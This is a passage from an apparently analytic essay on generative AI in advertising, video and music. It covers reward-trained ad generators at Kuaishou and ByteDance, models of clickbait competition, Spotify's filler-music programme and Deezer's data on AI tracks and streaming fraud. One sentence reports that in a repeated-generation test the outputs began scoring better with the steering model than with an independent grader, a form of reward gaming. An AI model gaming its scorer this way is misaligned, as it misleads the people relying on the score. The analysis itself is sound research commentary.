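where x is the advertiser's original text, y is the model's variation and r is the score. KL measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point, and the last term discourages long-winded text. The weights α and β set the strength of the two penalties. The drift penalty matters for the comparison with a recommender, because it keeps the model searching near the text it could already write.

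In a test from 16 February to 25 April 2024, Jiang and colleagues randomly gave each of 34,849 advertisers in the United States either the new model or an earlier one that had learned to imitate a curated set of advertisements. Advertisers with the new model had click-through rates 6.7% higher, roughly 3.3% instead of 3.1%. The standard error implies a 95% interval from under 1% to about 13%, so the true gain could be small. Advertisers with the new model also created more variations, 19.9 on average instead of 16.8, which suggests that they liked its suggestions better.

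The experiment compared two models, so it cannot show whether machine text beats human text. Advertisers also chose which suggestions to run and could edit or ignore them. The feedback loop ran only once, on historical data that mostly came from human writers. Jiang and colleagues name this as a limitation and suggest that a model that learned continually from its own advertisements might adapt to new trends and perhaps discover some. They were all current or former Meta employees, and Meta profits from more effective advertisements, but the random assignment makes the main result reasonably credible.

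Lee and colleagues compared machine text with human text by sending 5.1 million people a promotional email in 50 versions. Human writers wrote ten, and a language model derived the other forty from human text and refined them in one round. People reviewed the candidates before launch, and software then moved traffic towards the versions that recipients opened most. The language model produced the six best versions, and the best of them had an open rate 45.1% higher than the best human one. The corresponding leads were 46.7% in a push-notification campaign and 36.2% in a second email campaign.

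The worked example suggests some caution about these figures, because the best of forty attempts is usually better than the best of ten, even if the same writer makes them all. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of forty is expected to be 2.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten 1.54. The other two campaigns were similarly lopsided, with ten machine versions against three human ones and twenty-five against seven. Lee and colleagues also report that only 22 of the 50 emails beat the average human version. At least two of those 22 were human, so no more than about half of the machine's emails beat it. The typical machine email seems to have been ordinary. The system won because it could easily make many attempts and let recipients choose among them, while the human writers didn't have forty attempts or the ranking model's advice.

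The ranking model was poor at predicting how individual emails would perform. The email it ranked first finished 43rd of 50, and the winner was 19th on its list. Its top ten contained none of the six emails that beat the best human one, though its top thirty contained five. Lee and colleagues conclude that such a model should guide what goes into a test, and that people's responses should decide the winner.

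### Kuaishou's videos on demand

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users, has gone further and joined a generator to its recommender. *Recommendation as Generation* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) describes a system that predicts what a user would like to see and then makes it. Its example is a woman aged 25 to 34 who is interested in young mothers' lifestyles, baby care, household essentials and good value.

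The system first needs a way to represent interests. An AI model that processes video and text converts each existing video into two lists of numbers, one for its content (who and what appears in it) and one for its creative style (such as rhythm and atmosphere). The system then compresses each list into a few code numbers by finding the nearest match among 8,192 reference patterns, subtracting it, and repeating the process with what remains. Videos with similar codes are similar in content or style. Four code numbers allow about 4.5 quadrillion combinations, so nearly all possible codes belong to no existing video. These codes are a rough practical version of the space X.

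A second model uses a user's profile and viewing history to predict the codes of videos the user would respond to, which takes about a tenth of a second. Kuaishou already used a model of this type, which the industry calls "generative", but the earlier version generated only codes and then looked up existing videos that matched them, so it was still a recommender with a fixed pool.

The new system also uses the predicted codes to make a video. An instruction model turns the codes and information about the product to advertise into a shot-by-shot script that specifies scenes, camera movements and pacing. It learned from scripts that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had written for existing videos. For the woman in the example, the codes would call for something like a baby product in a setting that suits her taste.

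The "video generation agents" come next, and they are a single language model in three roles. It plans the visuals as a storyboard, then fits speech and music to them, then adds subtitles, transitions and a prompt to buy. It uses separate video generators and audio tools to produce the material, and may revise the result up to twice. The process takes about three minutes.

Audience response enters through the reward that trains these models. In simplified form, the reward for a video is

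R = F − λ₁·max(0, a − A) − λ₂·max(0, q − Q),

where F is user feedback, A measures how well the video matches the predicted interest, and Q measures its quality. The thresholds a and q are minimum standards, and the weights λ₁ and λ₂ rise or fall during training to enforce them. A video that falls short of a standard loses points, but one that exceeds it gains nothing extra, so above the minimum only feedback counts. Quality in this system is a constraint on the pursuit of clicks and purchases.

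The generator learns partly from what users do, such as clicking, liking or buying. Because these actions are rare and often come late, Cheng and colleagues also give it feedback based on the responses that Kuaishou's existing ranking models predict from users.

Three minutes is too long to keep a user waiting, so the system generates most videos in advance. After predicting a user's codes, it shows a stored video that matches them in both content and style, if one exists. If only the content matches, it shows that video and orders a version in the missing style for later. If nothing matches, it shows the nearest available video and puts the missing one near the front of the queue. Kuaishou's system therefore still selects from a pool at the moment of viewing, but it keeps adding videos that it predicts users will want and the pool lacks. Everyone with the same codes can get the same video,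 so the videos are less personal than "personalised" suggests.

Cheng and colleagues measured the system's effect on revenue in live advertising. Replacing the older ranker with generative retrieval, which predicts codes but shows existing videos, raised revenue by 3.526%. Adding the separate codes for content and style, still without generated videos, raised it by 0.902% over generative retrieval alone. The full system, with generated videos and reward training, earned 1.870% more than generative retrieval alone.

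Cheng and colleagues attribute the whole 1.870% gain to video generation, but by their own figures the new codes alone account for about half of it. Generation and its reward training together added roughly one percentage point. The test cannot separate the effects of these two, because the reward training also affected the model that predicts users' interests, and no version of the system generated videos without that training. It also cannot separate the benefit of tailoring videos from that of having more of them. They do not report how long the test ran or how uncertain the figures are. They were working for Kuaishou and tested only advertising.

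One per cent of a large platform's advertising revenue is a lot of money, so Kuaishou has good reason to keep generating videos. But better selection earned it more than four times as much as generation did. That may not be surprising for an early version of the technology, and the gain from generation could grow as the videos improve and the delay shrinks. For now, the result is more consistent with a generator filling gaps in an already large pool than with the steep gains in the worked example.

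### Learning from its own output

Kuaishou's paper gives results for the finished system and does not show whether successive batches improve. A test by ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, comes closer to showing one turn of the loop. *AgenticGen* (Bu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that chooses a strategy for a video advertisement, such as editing the advertiser's footage or generating new scenes, and then writes detailed instructions for the tools that make it. ByteDance first trained the model to imitate a larger one, then deployed it.

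A ranking system shows some videos more than others, so a high click count may reflect the ranking more than the video. To find out which generated videos people preferred, Bu and colleagues therefore set aside a share of TikTok's advertising traffic, attached twelve generated videos to each product, and showed users one of the twelve at random. They counted a video only after it had been shown at least 1,000 times. They then compared the most and least successful videos in each group and trained the model to favour the choices behind the successful ones.

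In a live test, the retrained model's videos had a click-through rate 2.72% higher than those of the model that only imitated. Conversions (such as purchases) per click rose by 2.63%, and the total value to advertisers, which counts each conversion at the price the advertiser bid for it, rose by 9.61%. People responded to machine-made videos, their responses changed the model, and the changed model did better with other people. A recommender cannot take this step. However, Bu and colleagues, who were also testing their own employer's product, report only one cycle of data collection and training and have not shown that a second would yield as much.

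They had a weak signal to learn from. Their reward model was right 60.85% of the time when predicting which of two videos had drawn more clicks, against 50% for guessing. Some of this error is unavoidable. At a click-through rate of 3%, as in the Facebook test, 1,000 showings would produce about thirty clicks, give or take five or six, so chance alone would often reverse the order of two similar videos. In the terms of the worked example, much of the top videos' advantage is luck, which does not carry over to the next batch.

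Bu and colleagues also found that clicks and quality were only loosely related. They trained another model to judge videos by TikTok's expert standards for scripts, images, sound and consistency with the product. It agreed with human raters on 69.5% of pairs of videos, but it picked the video with more clicks only 53.3% of the time. When they rewarded the generator for expert quality alone, their measure of its commercial performance barely improved. They used both rewards, partly because a video can attract clicks through clickbait or despite visible glitches, and training on clicks alone would not discourage either.

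### Why advertising is the easy case

Advertising suits a closed loop unusually well. People click or don't click within seconds, the platform records it, and the advertiser supplies the facts about the product. Hardly anyone follows the maker of an advertisement as they would follow a singer. Feedback on songs and stories is much slower. "The Adult I Dreamed Of" took ten weeks to get from the top of YouTube's daily chart to the top of Melon's. A music generator that waited that long for feedback would complete about five rounds a year. Apps that show only AI-made video might provide faster feedback, if people use them.

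A platform could speed up the loop by using a model of the audience to judge each batch, as Kuaishou partly does. The loop could then run thousands of times without anybody watching or listening. But the only direct test of repeated rounds here, by Lee and colleagues, went wrong in the second round, when the text began to score better with the steering model than with the independent grader. Human listeners would still have to correct the model from time to time, and the speed of a useful loop would depend on how often they did. Under these conditions, a platform could replace human songwriters much sooner than it could replace human listeners.

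## Is generation only a stronger form of selection?

A generator that learns from its audience can do something that no recommender can, but so far companies have done this mainly with advertisements, for modest gains. A sceptic could accept this and still argue that generation differs from selection only in degree. Songwriters adjusted their songs to the charts long before machines wrote any, so audience response already shaped new songs. Machines also learned to write songs from human songs, so perhaps they only rearrange what people have made. The first objection is about incentives and the second is about where new culture comes from, so one could be right and the other wrong.

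### Creators who make what ranking rewards

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, work out mathematically what happens when creators compete for a place in a feed. Their model has a platform, its users and two or more creators. Each creator makes one work and decides how much quality to put into it and how many "gaming tricks", meaning cheap ways of attracting attention that users dislike, such as a sensational headline or a tone of outrage. In the simplest version, a work with quality q and tricks g has these properties:

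- engagement = q + g
- benefit to the user = q − g/t + a
- cost to the creator = q + γg

Here t is the user's tolerance for tricks, and a is the benefit of a work on which the creator spent no effort. A trick takes γ times as much effort as a unit of quality, where γ is at least 0 and less than 1.

The creators choose their works without seeing one another's. A user then arrives, and the platform shows the work with the most engagement among those that would leave this user no worse off than doing something else. The creator of that work receives a payoff of 1, and every creator bears the cost of their own work.

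Immorlica and colleagues look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no creator can gain by changing only their own. Tricks raise engagement at lower cost than quality does, so a creator adds them until the user gets no net benefit and is about to leave. Extra quality is useful mainly because it lets the creator add more tricks. The model therefore predicts that quality and tricks rise together, so even very good works will have clickbait headlines. Creators vary their choices at random, because a rival who knew a creator's fixed choice could win by offering slightly more. In equilibrium, a work's chance of winning equals its production cost, so creators make no profit on average.

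Suppose there are two creators, tricks cost nothing (γ = 0), t = 1 and a = 0.5. In equilibrium each creator picks a quality between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and adds 0.5 more in tricks than in quality. A work of quality 0.8 costs 0.8 and beats its rival 80% of the time. The user sees the better of the two works. Its quality averages 0.67 and its tricks average 1.17, so the user's benefit is exactly zero. The same formulas give the results for two other ways of choosing what to show:

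| The platform shows | Average quality seen | Average tricks seen | Average benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most engaging work | 0.67 | 1.17 | 0 |
| The work of highest quality | 0.67 | 0 | 1.17 |
| A work at random | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Users would do better here if the platform chose works at random. Creators would then make no effort, but even an effortless work is worth 0.5 to users, and competition for engagement uses up that value. Immorlica and colleagues prove that random choice is better for users than ranking by engagement whenever all users have the same tolerance and effortless works have some value. When users differ in tolerance, either method can be better. Ranking by quality is best for users, but Immorlica and colleagues treat it as an ideal because a platform cannot always tell from its data how good a work is.

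Making tricks harder lowers quality, because creators still need them to win and have less effort left for quality. If a trick takes half as much effort as a unit of quality, the average quality that users see in this example falls from 0.67 to 0.28. Immorlica and colleagues therefore suggest that platforms might benefit from publishing their ranking formulas, since creators otherwise spend effort working them out. They also show that ranking by engagement can produce less engagement than ranking by quality if users differ enough in their tolerance for tricks. Each creator then aims at one group of users, and a small group does not justify much effort.

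In this model, human creators make all the works, and ranking by engagement is enough to fill the platform with clickbait and leave users with works they barely prefer to nothing. Anyone who blames generative AI for a flood of such material has to show that it adds something to what these creators would do without it.

There is less evidence that real creators behave like this. Immorlica and colleagues tested the prediction that tricks and quality go together, using survey answers from 1,730 Twitter users about the top tweets in their feeds. They measured tricks by how angry the author seemed, and quality by the number of favourites. The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.13 in the feed that Twitter ranked by engagement and 0.09 in the chronological one. Favourites are a form of engagement, so the result may show only that anger attracts them. It also cannot show that the ranking made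 authors angrier.

Facebook provides a more direct case. In 2018 it changed its feed to favour posts that drew comments and shares. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021, from the company's internal documents, that one Polish political party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative, and attributed this to the change. This is one team's estimate of its own behaviour, but it describes people making different posts because software had changed which posts it showed.

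### Music made to order for Spotify

Spotify's editors rewarded the music they wanted and also worked with companies that supplied it. The American journalist Liz Pelly spent more than a year interviewing former employees and musicians and reading internal records for her book *Mood Machine*. In a radio interview, KJZZ's *If you think Spotify was designed to be a music platform* (2025), she describes a programme she found called Perfect Fit Content. Production companies on a list of licensors provided tracks at a lower royalty rate. A team of editors oversaw the kinds of playlist where this music did well and gave it preference.

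The programme suited a kind of listening that Spotify had encouraged for years. In *The Perfect Playlist Problem*, an interview on the podcast Phantom Power, Pelly traces this encouragement to about 2012. According to someone close to the company, a study that Spotify commissioned around then found that most of its listeners wanted music they could put on and leave playing. Spotify turned towards playlists for moods and activities, such as relaxing or exercising. Pelly distinguishes between knowing what people like and knowing what they won't skip, and users in the model of Immorlica and colleagues end up with works that they merely won't skip.

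MusicRadar's *What I uncovered was an elaborate internal program*, an article about the book's excerpt in Harper's Magazine, reports that former curators felt growing pressure to add these tracks. One source summed up the thinking as replacing more and more music as long as the numbers rose, "because if the user doesn't notice, then it's fine". The article also describes a 2022 investigation by the Swedish newspaper Dagens Nyheter, which compared streaming data with a Swedish copyright society's records and found 20 songwriters behind more than 500 artist names. Some of the artists had invented biographies, much like the synthetic disguise that Adorno thought the industry would need if individual makers disappeared. Spotify has denied creating the tracks itself. Pelly claims that it arranged for them to be on its playlists.

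People thus produced nearly everything critics fear from music generators, including cheap, anonymous and interchangeable tracks that fit a slot in a playlist. Machines have since begun to make such tracks too. *Ghost Artists and the Rise of Perfect Fit Content on Streaming*, from the music-data company Chartmetric, could trace only five of the 100 artists on the playlist Peaceful Retreat directly to real people. It describes such artists as a mixture of AI projects and pseudonymous work.

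But listeners' responses to Perfect Fit Content hardly reached the people writing it. Composers told Pelly that they submitted their tracks to the production company and did not really know what happened next. The responses did guide the editors, who could add more tracks of the same kind. With a generator, they can also shape how new tracks are made.

### Speed, cost and information

A generator could be faster and cheaper than these composers and could use much more information. Kuaishou's system, for instance, takes about three minutes to make a video for a taste it has predicted. It is less clear that any of these advantages is a difference in kind.

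Speed alone makes generation different from selection only in degree. Songwriters who copy hits already follow the procedure in the worked example of repeated selection. If each round takes them a month and takes a machine a day, the machine could do in a year what would take them about thirty years, but only if listeners respond that quickly. Speed might have a new kind of effect if people needed the time between rounds, perhaps to get tired of a style or to object to it. That seems plausible, but it would need separate evidence.

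In the two-creator example from the model of Immorlica and colleagues, if quality costs half as much, creators put in twice as much of it, and the average quality that users see rises from 0.67 to 1.33. But creators also add enough tricks to use up the gain, so users still get no benefit. Cheaper production makes more difference for small audiences. A creator who can reach only a hundredth of the users will not spend much on them, but might make them something better if it cost a hundredth as much. Generative AI could therefore bring better works for minority tastes, which Adorno would not have expected. Cheap recording equipment had a similar effect, though, so this is also a difference of degree.

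The creators in the model know exactly how much each kind of user will put up with. Real creators have to guess, so some of their works are better than they need to be to hold an audience. A generator trained on users' responses would presumably estimate this more accurately, which would also bring platforms closer to the outcome that the model already predicts without any generator.

The model assumes, however, that creators only want exposure. A real musician may turn down a job, put a strange chord into a lullaby, or spend the money from filler tracks on an album that nobody asked for. According to Pelly, some of the composers behind Perfect Fit Content took the work because their own releases did not earn enough. A platform that only ranks works can bury unwanted ones, but it still has to attract creators. Machine production could remove that need, which no improvement in ranking could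 do, so generation differs from selection in kind.

How much the loss of independent makers matters depends on what their independence achieved. In background music it seems to have achieved little, since production companies found enough people willing to write to order under pseudonyms. The American musicians' union did better in the 1940s because its members could refuse work together. Incentives therefore explain clickbait and filler without generative AI, but they give no reason to think that platforms will keep needing human makers.

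### Models as libraries and markets

The other argument for continuity is about the material that generators work with. The political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans made it in Science in 2025. They class large models, the kind behind today's chatbots and image generators, as cultural and social technologies rather than intelligent agents in the making. Among earlier technologies of this kind, writing and print let people use what others have learned, and markets and bureaucracies organise information that no single person could gather. A price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know and want, and a census category condenses a population, though both lose detail. On this view, a large model condenses an enormous body of human writing and images and lets people draw on it in new arrangements.

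A song generator would then be closer to an unusually flexible library than to a songwriter, though that would not make it harmless. Farrell and his co-authors have an answer to fears about machines with goals of their own, but the disempowerment thesis does not rest on those fears, because a market can stop needing workers without becoming a mind.

*The dynamics of cultural systems* (Jansson, 2026) links generation to selection more explicitly. It describes culture as a process of filtering, in which people accept, change and recombine what they meet according to how well it fits what they already believe and do. Collaborative filtering automates part of this process by selecting whose tastes a listener should trust. In Jansson's account, generative AI adds automated creation. A language model favours continuations that fit the grammar, style and topic so far, and later training and safety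 measures steer it towards some kinds of text and away from others. On this view, generation is itself selection from possible works instead of existing ones.

Generation can accurately be described as selection among possible works, but this doesn't settle much, because the same is true of human composing. A composer chooses each note from the notes available. If that counts as selection, there was never a difference between a songwriter and a radio programmer. The difference is clear for a platform, which can only show people songs that already exist.

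*Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) looks instead at how a technology exerts its influence. Sociologists have long studied algorithms that affect people by classifying, predicting or sorting things that already exist. A language model generates new formulations, though people and institutions still decide which ones last. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite a preprint which found that words typical of language models have become more frequent in unscripted speech since the release of ChatGPT. If so, machine phrasing can spread through conversations in which nobody is using a machine, even if no company retrains a model. But the words already existed, so the finding shows machines transmitting culture more than inventing it. Liapis and Panagopoulos also insist on separating changes that machines cause from changes that would have happened anyway, which is difficult for vocabulary because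 it changes so readily.

The comparison with libraries and markets has another weakness. A price condenses the wheat trade and a catalogue condenses a library, but neither can replace the wheat or the books. A model that has condensed a million songs can produce new songs that compete with them for places on the same playlist. Anthologies and abridgements have also competed with their sources, but each drew on a few works and took an editor some time, whereas a generator can compete with everything in its training data at once.

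Evans, who co-wrote the Science article, has since described generative AI in stronger terms. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) keeps the label "cultural and social technology" but calls generative agents a "qualitatively new coordinating substrate". It argues that the same machinery now serves as a mirror, which measures a culture, and as an engine, which acts on it. As the measurements become more exact, it says, forecasts of where the culture is going become worse, because the measuring instruments now take part in the culture. The terms come from a study of financial models, which helped to shape the markets they described. A recommender also changes the tastes it measures, so the mirror and the engine do not identify what is qualitatively new about generative AI.

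### The evidence from Go

A more direct objection to the library view is that machines can produce variation that people had not produced. The best measurements concern the sudden improvement in human Go play after 2016. In 2023, Minkyu Shin and colleagues published an analysis of more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They judged each move with a superhuman Go program, which estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the moves the program would have chosen. A smaller gap meant a better decision. The comparison required 58 billion hypothetical positions. They also identified new moves, meaning those that had not appeared earlier in the recorded games.

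As professional Go players' decisions improved, new moves became more common and became associated with better decisions. Shin and colleagues compared periods, so other changes in professional Go around 2016 could have contributed. But after decades of little change, the arrival of superhuman programs is by far the most likely cause.

A library could hardly have given professionals AlphaGo's new ideas, because they had already studied the recorded games of the past closely and the ideas were not in them. The Go evidence therefore refutes any general claim that machines can only rearrange what people have made. It is less damaging to the argument in Science, because AlphaGo improved by playing against itself and was not a large model of the kind that Farrell and his co-authors describe.

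### Why art is harder

Music has no equivalent of winning, so nobody can check a strange song the way a Go player can check a strange move. People also have reason to trust Go programs to grade human play, because the programs have beaten the best human players. A program that graded songs could measure how much they resembled earlier songs or how many people played them, but neither is what most listeners mean by a good song.

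Jansson offers a reason to think that this is more than a measurement problem. In his account, the standards by which people judge a new practice are themselves part of culture. In tuning, for example, the purest intervals have simple frequency ratios, but most Western music instead uses equal temperament, a slightly impure system that lets musicians change key and makes instruments easier to standardise. Musicians adopted it because it suited the rest of musical practice, though a listener who cared only for purity might have judged it worse. The quality of a song unlike anything before it would likewise depend on listeners' standards, which the song might change, so a machine could not discover that quality first as a fact independent of those standards.

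A system could use audience response as its score, trying songs far from existing ones and keeping whatever listeners liked, much as AlphaGo kept whatever won. But it would need human listeners, because their responses can't be programmed exactly as the rules of Go can. AlphaGo could play as many games as its makers had the computing power for, without any person present. The longest attempt so far, DarwinTunes, is discouraging because it drifted towards harmonies that Western listeners already liked. A better system might get further from existing music, but it would find whatever held people's attention, which could be new without being worth having.

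Some parts of art have rules that a machine can check. A sonnet has to scan, a fugue has to follow the rules of counterpoint, and a visual effect may have to look real. Machines may surprise people in these areas, as they did in Go, but audiences rarely judge a poem or a piece of music by such rules alone.

The effect of Go programs on human players may carry over to fields such as music better than the programs' own inventions. Go professionals did more than copy the programs, and musicians could likewise develop an odd phrase from a generator into something the generator would not have made. Jansson leaves open whether language models will mostly conserve present norms and biases, by learning them and reproducing them everywhere, or whether new combinations will lead to substantial innovation. Even if the models only recombine, they could still innovate, because on his account people create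 by recombining too.

The library view describes current music and text generators fairly well, though machines are capable of more. A musical counterpart of the Go result would be a style that first appeared in machine output and that human musicians then took up and extended. This would be hard to prove, because a style has no winning rate and critics could always argue that some older recording already had it.

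## Does machine-made work find an audience when platforms do not promote it?

If a new style first appeared in machine output, people would have to hear it before any musician could adopt it. Whether they hear it depends largely on the companies that run playlists and feeds. Deezer, a French streaming service, receives huge numbers of fully AI-generated tracks and recommends none that it detects, so its figures show roughly how much of an audience such music finds without being recommended. OpenAI and Meta have tried the opposite with video, building feeds that show only AI-made clips.

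### The demand-side argument

An argument about misinformation predicts small audiences in both cases. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Felix Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) asked whether cheap generated text and images would lead people to consume more false information. Relying on the economist Herbert Simon's point that attention is scarce, they argued that extra misinformation spreads further only if people want more than they can find, or if there was little of it before.

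Misinformation meets neither condition, in their view. It is already free, plentiful and cheap to make, and most of it goes unnoticed. A small group of very active users consumes most of it, and the average internet user consumes very little. These active users have no special access to it, but they tend to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions. Conspiracy theories are about equally easy to find everywhere, yet more popular in more corrupt countries.

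Generative AI does not increase the number of things people can look at, so most of the additional material will go unseen. On this account, the main obstacle is reaching people rather than making the material. Simon, Altay and Mercier don't expect better quality to change this either. They argue that reliable content is so much more common that generative AI would have to improve the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to tip the balance toward misinformation.

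They acknowledge that their evidence comes mostly from wealthy democracies. Simon and Altay later applied the argument to voting in *Generative AI and elections* and still called the concerns overblown. Neither work tests the argument on songs or entertainment.

### Half the uploads and few of the plays

Deezer has used software to detect fully AI-generated tracks since January 2025. It excludes the tracks it detects from its algorithmic recommendations and editors' playlists, and since June 2025 it has labelled the albums that contain them. Listeners can still search for, save and play these tracks.

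The history below combines Deezer's announcements with two press reports. The first daily count comes from The Decoder's *The flood of AI music*, and the matching share of uploads comes from The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026).

| Date | Fully AI-generated tracks a day | Share of uploads | Share of all plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | about 10,000 | about 10% | – |
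| November 2025 | over 50,000 | 34% | about 0.5% |
| April 2026 | nearly 75,000 | 44% | 1–3% |
| June 2026 | about 90,000 | over 50% at peak | 1–3% |
| October 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | 1–3% |

AI-generated tracks made up more than half of new uploads to Deezer on peak days in June, according to the notes to *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). The monthly average may have been lower, though The Next Web took the figure to cover the whole month.

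Deezer found that up to 85% of plays of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning they came from bots or other automated playback. If that rate still holds, genuine plays of AI tracks make up between 0.15% and 0.45% of all plays. The same calculation for November 2025, when Deezer (2025) put the fraudulent share at up to 70%, gives 0.15%. The genuine share may therefore have tripled in under a year or not grown at all.

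If the demand-side argument is right, these figures are low because nobody was short of songs. Deezer's explanation is that its own exclusion policy limits how many people the tracks reach. Its data cannot separate the two explanations because it excluded every AI track it found, leaving no comparison group. Deezer could create one by recommending a small random sample of the tracks.

The comparison with all plays is also harsh, since a new song by an unknown person competes with decades of hits too. According to Paste Magazine's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated* (2026), the 13.4 million AI tracks that Deezer identified in 2025 were roughly 1% of its 120 million songs, but the correct share is about 11%. Even so, a fairer comparison would be with new human tracks that Deezer did not recommend.

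Some evidence from outside Deezer supports the demand-side explanation. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) reports no sustained rise in listening to match the uploads. It also describes a survey by Luminate, a music-data company, in which interest in AI music fell between May and November 2025 as people who had been positive turned negative. About a third of respondents were indifferent.

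A few machine-made acts have nevertheless become popular. Bain's *In an AI age people still want the radio star* describes the Velvet Sundown, a supposed band that passed a million Spotify plays within weeks in 2025, before it emerged that its music, pictures and origin story were AI-generated. DW reports that "Walk My Walk" by Breaking Rust, another wholly artificial act, reached number one that November on Billboard's country digital song chart, which counts paid downloads, a small part of listening today. Like the Korean ballad, these hits show that people will play a generated song when it reaches them, but they are a handful among tens of millions of tracks.

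### Plays without listeners

Streaming fraud works because services generally pay royalties from a shared pool, divided according to plays. Someone who uploads tracks and has bots play them can collect a share, and AI generators make it easy to supply the tracks. The Decoder reports that a North Carolina man admitted taking over eight million dollars in royalties by having bots play hundreds of thousands of generated songs. Spreading the plays over so many songs presumably helped him avoid detection, because a sudden hit by an unknown artist would attract notice.

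Fraudsters faked plays without generated music before, and mostly still do. Deezer says 8% of all plays in 2025 were fraudulent. Even if AI tracks drew 3% of plays that year, and 85% of those plays were fraudulent, they would account for only about a third of the fraud. The true share was probably much smaller, since AI tracks still drew only about 0.5% of plays in November.

The North Carolina case contradicts one claim in the demand-side argument. Simon, Altay and Mercier say that information has no effect on the world until people see it. That is a natural claim to make about false news stories, but the songs in this case earned millions of dollars although hardly anyone heard them. A large supply can do harm without attracting any attention if a platform pays for plays and mistakes bots for people.

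The bots are a poor early example of the machine audiences that Kulveit and colleagues expect. They do not prefer one song to another or pass songs on, and the money they divert comes from human customers. The fraud also works only while the service believes that people are listening.

Platforms have set different rules for AI-generated music. The Decoder reports that Bandcamp, a site where musicians sell directly to fans, has banned it, while Apple Music relies on labels and distributors to declare it. Paste Magazine reports that Tidal pays no royalties for it. Deezer withholds royalties only for fraudulent plays. According to The Straits Times' *Deezer to launch AI music filter*, Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, told Reuters that if users want to listen to an AI track, someone should be paid for it.

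In July 2026 Deezer also announced that it would delete AI tracks used for fraud and those that nobody had played for six months. The second rule makes its policy of not recommending AI tracks much more severe, because a track that Deezer never recommends may well go unplayed for six months and then be deleted.

### What "at least one" track can show

Deezer (2026) reported in November that, of more than 53,000 people who joined from other streaming services in October, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in the playlists they brought with them. This seems to conflict with the tiny share of plays that AI-generated music receives.

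"At least one" is a weak measure, because a large collection will probably contain one of almost anything. Suppose that a share p of the tracks people save are AI-generated, and that a collection has n tracks. If AI tracks turn up at random, the chance that the collection contains at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

For 57% of collections to contain at least one AI track, AI tracks must make up an average of at least 0.84% of each collection if collections have 100 tracks, 0.17% if they have 500, and 0.08% if they have 1,000. The average could be higher because some people may save dozens of AI tracks, which would raise the average without raising the 57%. A typical collection could therefore contain hardly any AI music, which would fit AI music's small share of genuine plays on Deezer quite well.

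The measure also has little room left to rise. Under the same assumptions, tripling the share of AI tracks would raise it from 57% to about 92%, and further growth in that share would barely increase the measure.

Detection errors also matter more than usual here, because they add up across a person's songs. Deezer says its detector wrongly flags fewer than one human-made track in 10,000, but someone with 500 human-made songs would still have up to a 5% chance of at least one false alarm. Errors could therefore account for a few of the 57 percentage points, but not most of them.

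The figure does show that AI tracks had reached many ordinary users of services other than Deezer. It does not show whether those services had recommended the tracks, whether people knew they were saving AI music, or whether they ever played the tracks again. People who switch to Deezer may also be unusual. Some may have come because of its policy on AI music, and heavy collectors may be more likely to transfer their playlists.

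Deezer contrasts the 57% with a survey in which 74% of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists. Many people are probably mistaken, but the two figures come from different groups, so one should not be subtracted from the other. Music Week's headline, *Deezer/Ipsos survey reveals 1 in 2 users now have AI music* (2026), applies a finding about new subscribers to users in general, which the data do not support.

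Deezer also has a commercial interest in these numbers, because it has licensed its detector to other companies since January 2026. Billboard uses the detector to identify AI tracks in its charts. Large numbers of AI uploads, widespread fraud and unsuspecting listeners make the detector look necessary. The figures may still be accurate, but outsiders cannot easily check them. The average share of AI tracks in a collection would also have been more informative than the share of people who have at least one.

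### Whether listeners notice, and whether they mind

The survey was the second that Deezer had commissioned from the polling company Ipsos. For the first, in October 2025, Ipsos asked 9,000 adults in eight countries to listen to three tracks and decide whether each was fully AI-generated, as two of them were. Deezer reported that 97% of people "failed", and newspapers have widely repeated this figure as proof that listeners cannot tell the difference.

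Deezer does not say how many right answers counted as a pass. If people had to be right about all three tracks, someone guessing at random would pass 12.5% of the time. Only 3% passed, which would be much worse than chance. Listeners probably assumed that music was human unless something sounded wrong, and so missed the two generated tracks. The result also depends heavily on which three tracks they heard. It is good evidence that a well-chosen AI track can be mistaken for human music, but weaker evidence about the 90,000 AI tracks that Deezer receives every day.

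Ipsos asked many of the same questions about attitudes in both years. The first two rows of the table cover all respondents, and the rest cover only people who use streaming services.

| Opinion on fully AI-generated music | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms should label it | 80% | 80% |
| It should not appear in the main charts with human-made songs | 52% | 60% |
| I want to know if my service recommends it | 73% | 72% |
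| I would like to filter it out | 45% | 41% |
| I would skip it without listening | 40% | 43% |
| I would listen at least once, out of curiosity | 66% | 61% |

In 2026 the 80% figure also covered labels for AI-assisted music. Attitudes vary widely by country. According to Deezer, 61% of Brazilians think AI could be a valuable tool for making music, compared with 35% of all respondents. The share of Americans who think so fell 17 points in a year, to 37%.

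People who say they would skip AI music can do so only if they know which tracks are AI-made, so their stated dislike will have little effect on a service without labels. Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) announced a switch that removes fully AI-generated tracks, albums and artists from search results as well. The switch will not cover tracks that people made with some help from AI, which Lanternier told Reuters are harder to detect. This gap may become important, because a Rolling Stone investigation cited by The Decoder found that leading producers and songwriters were using AI generators and hiding it for fear of a public backlash. Plays of their songs do not count towards the 1–3%.

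### Feeds made only of AI video

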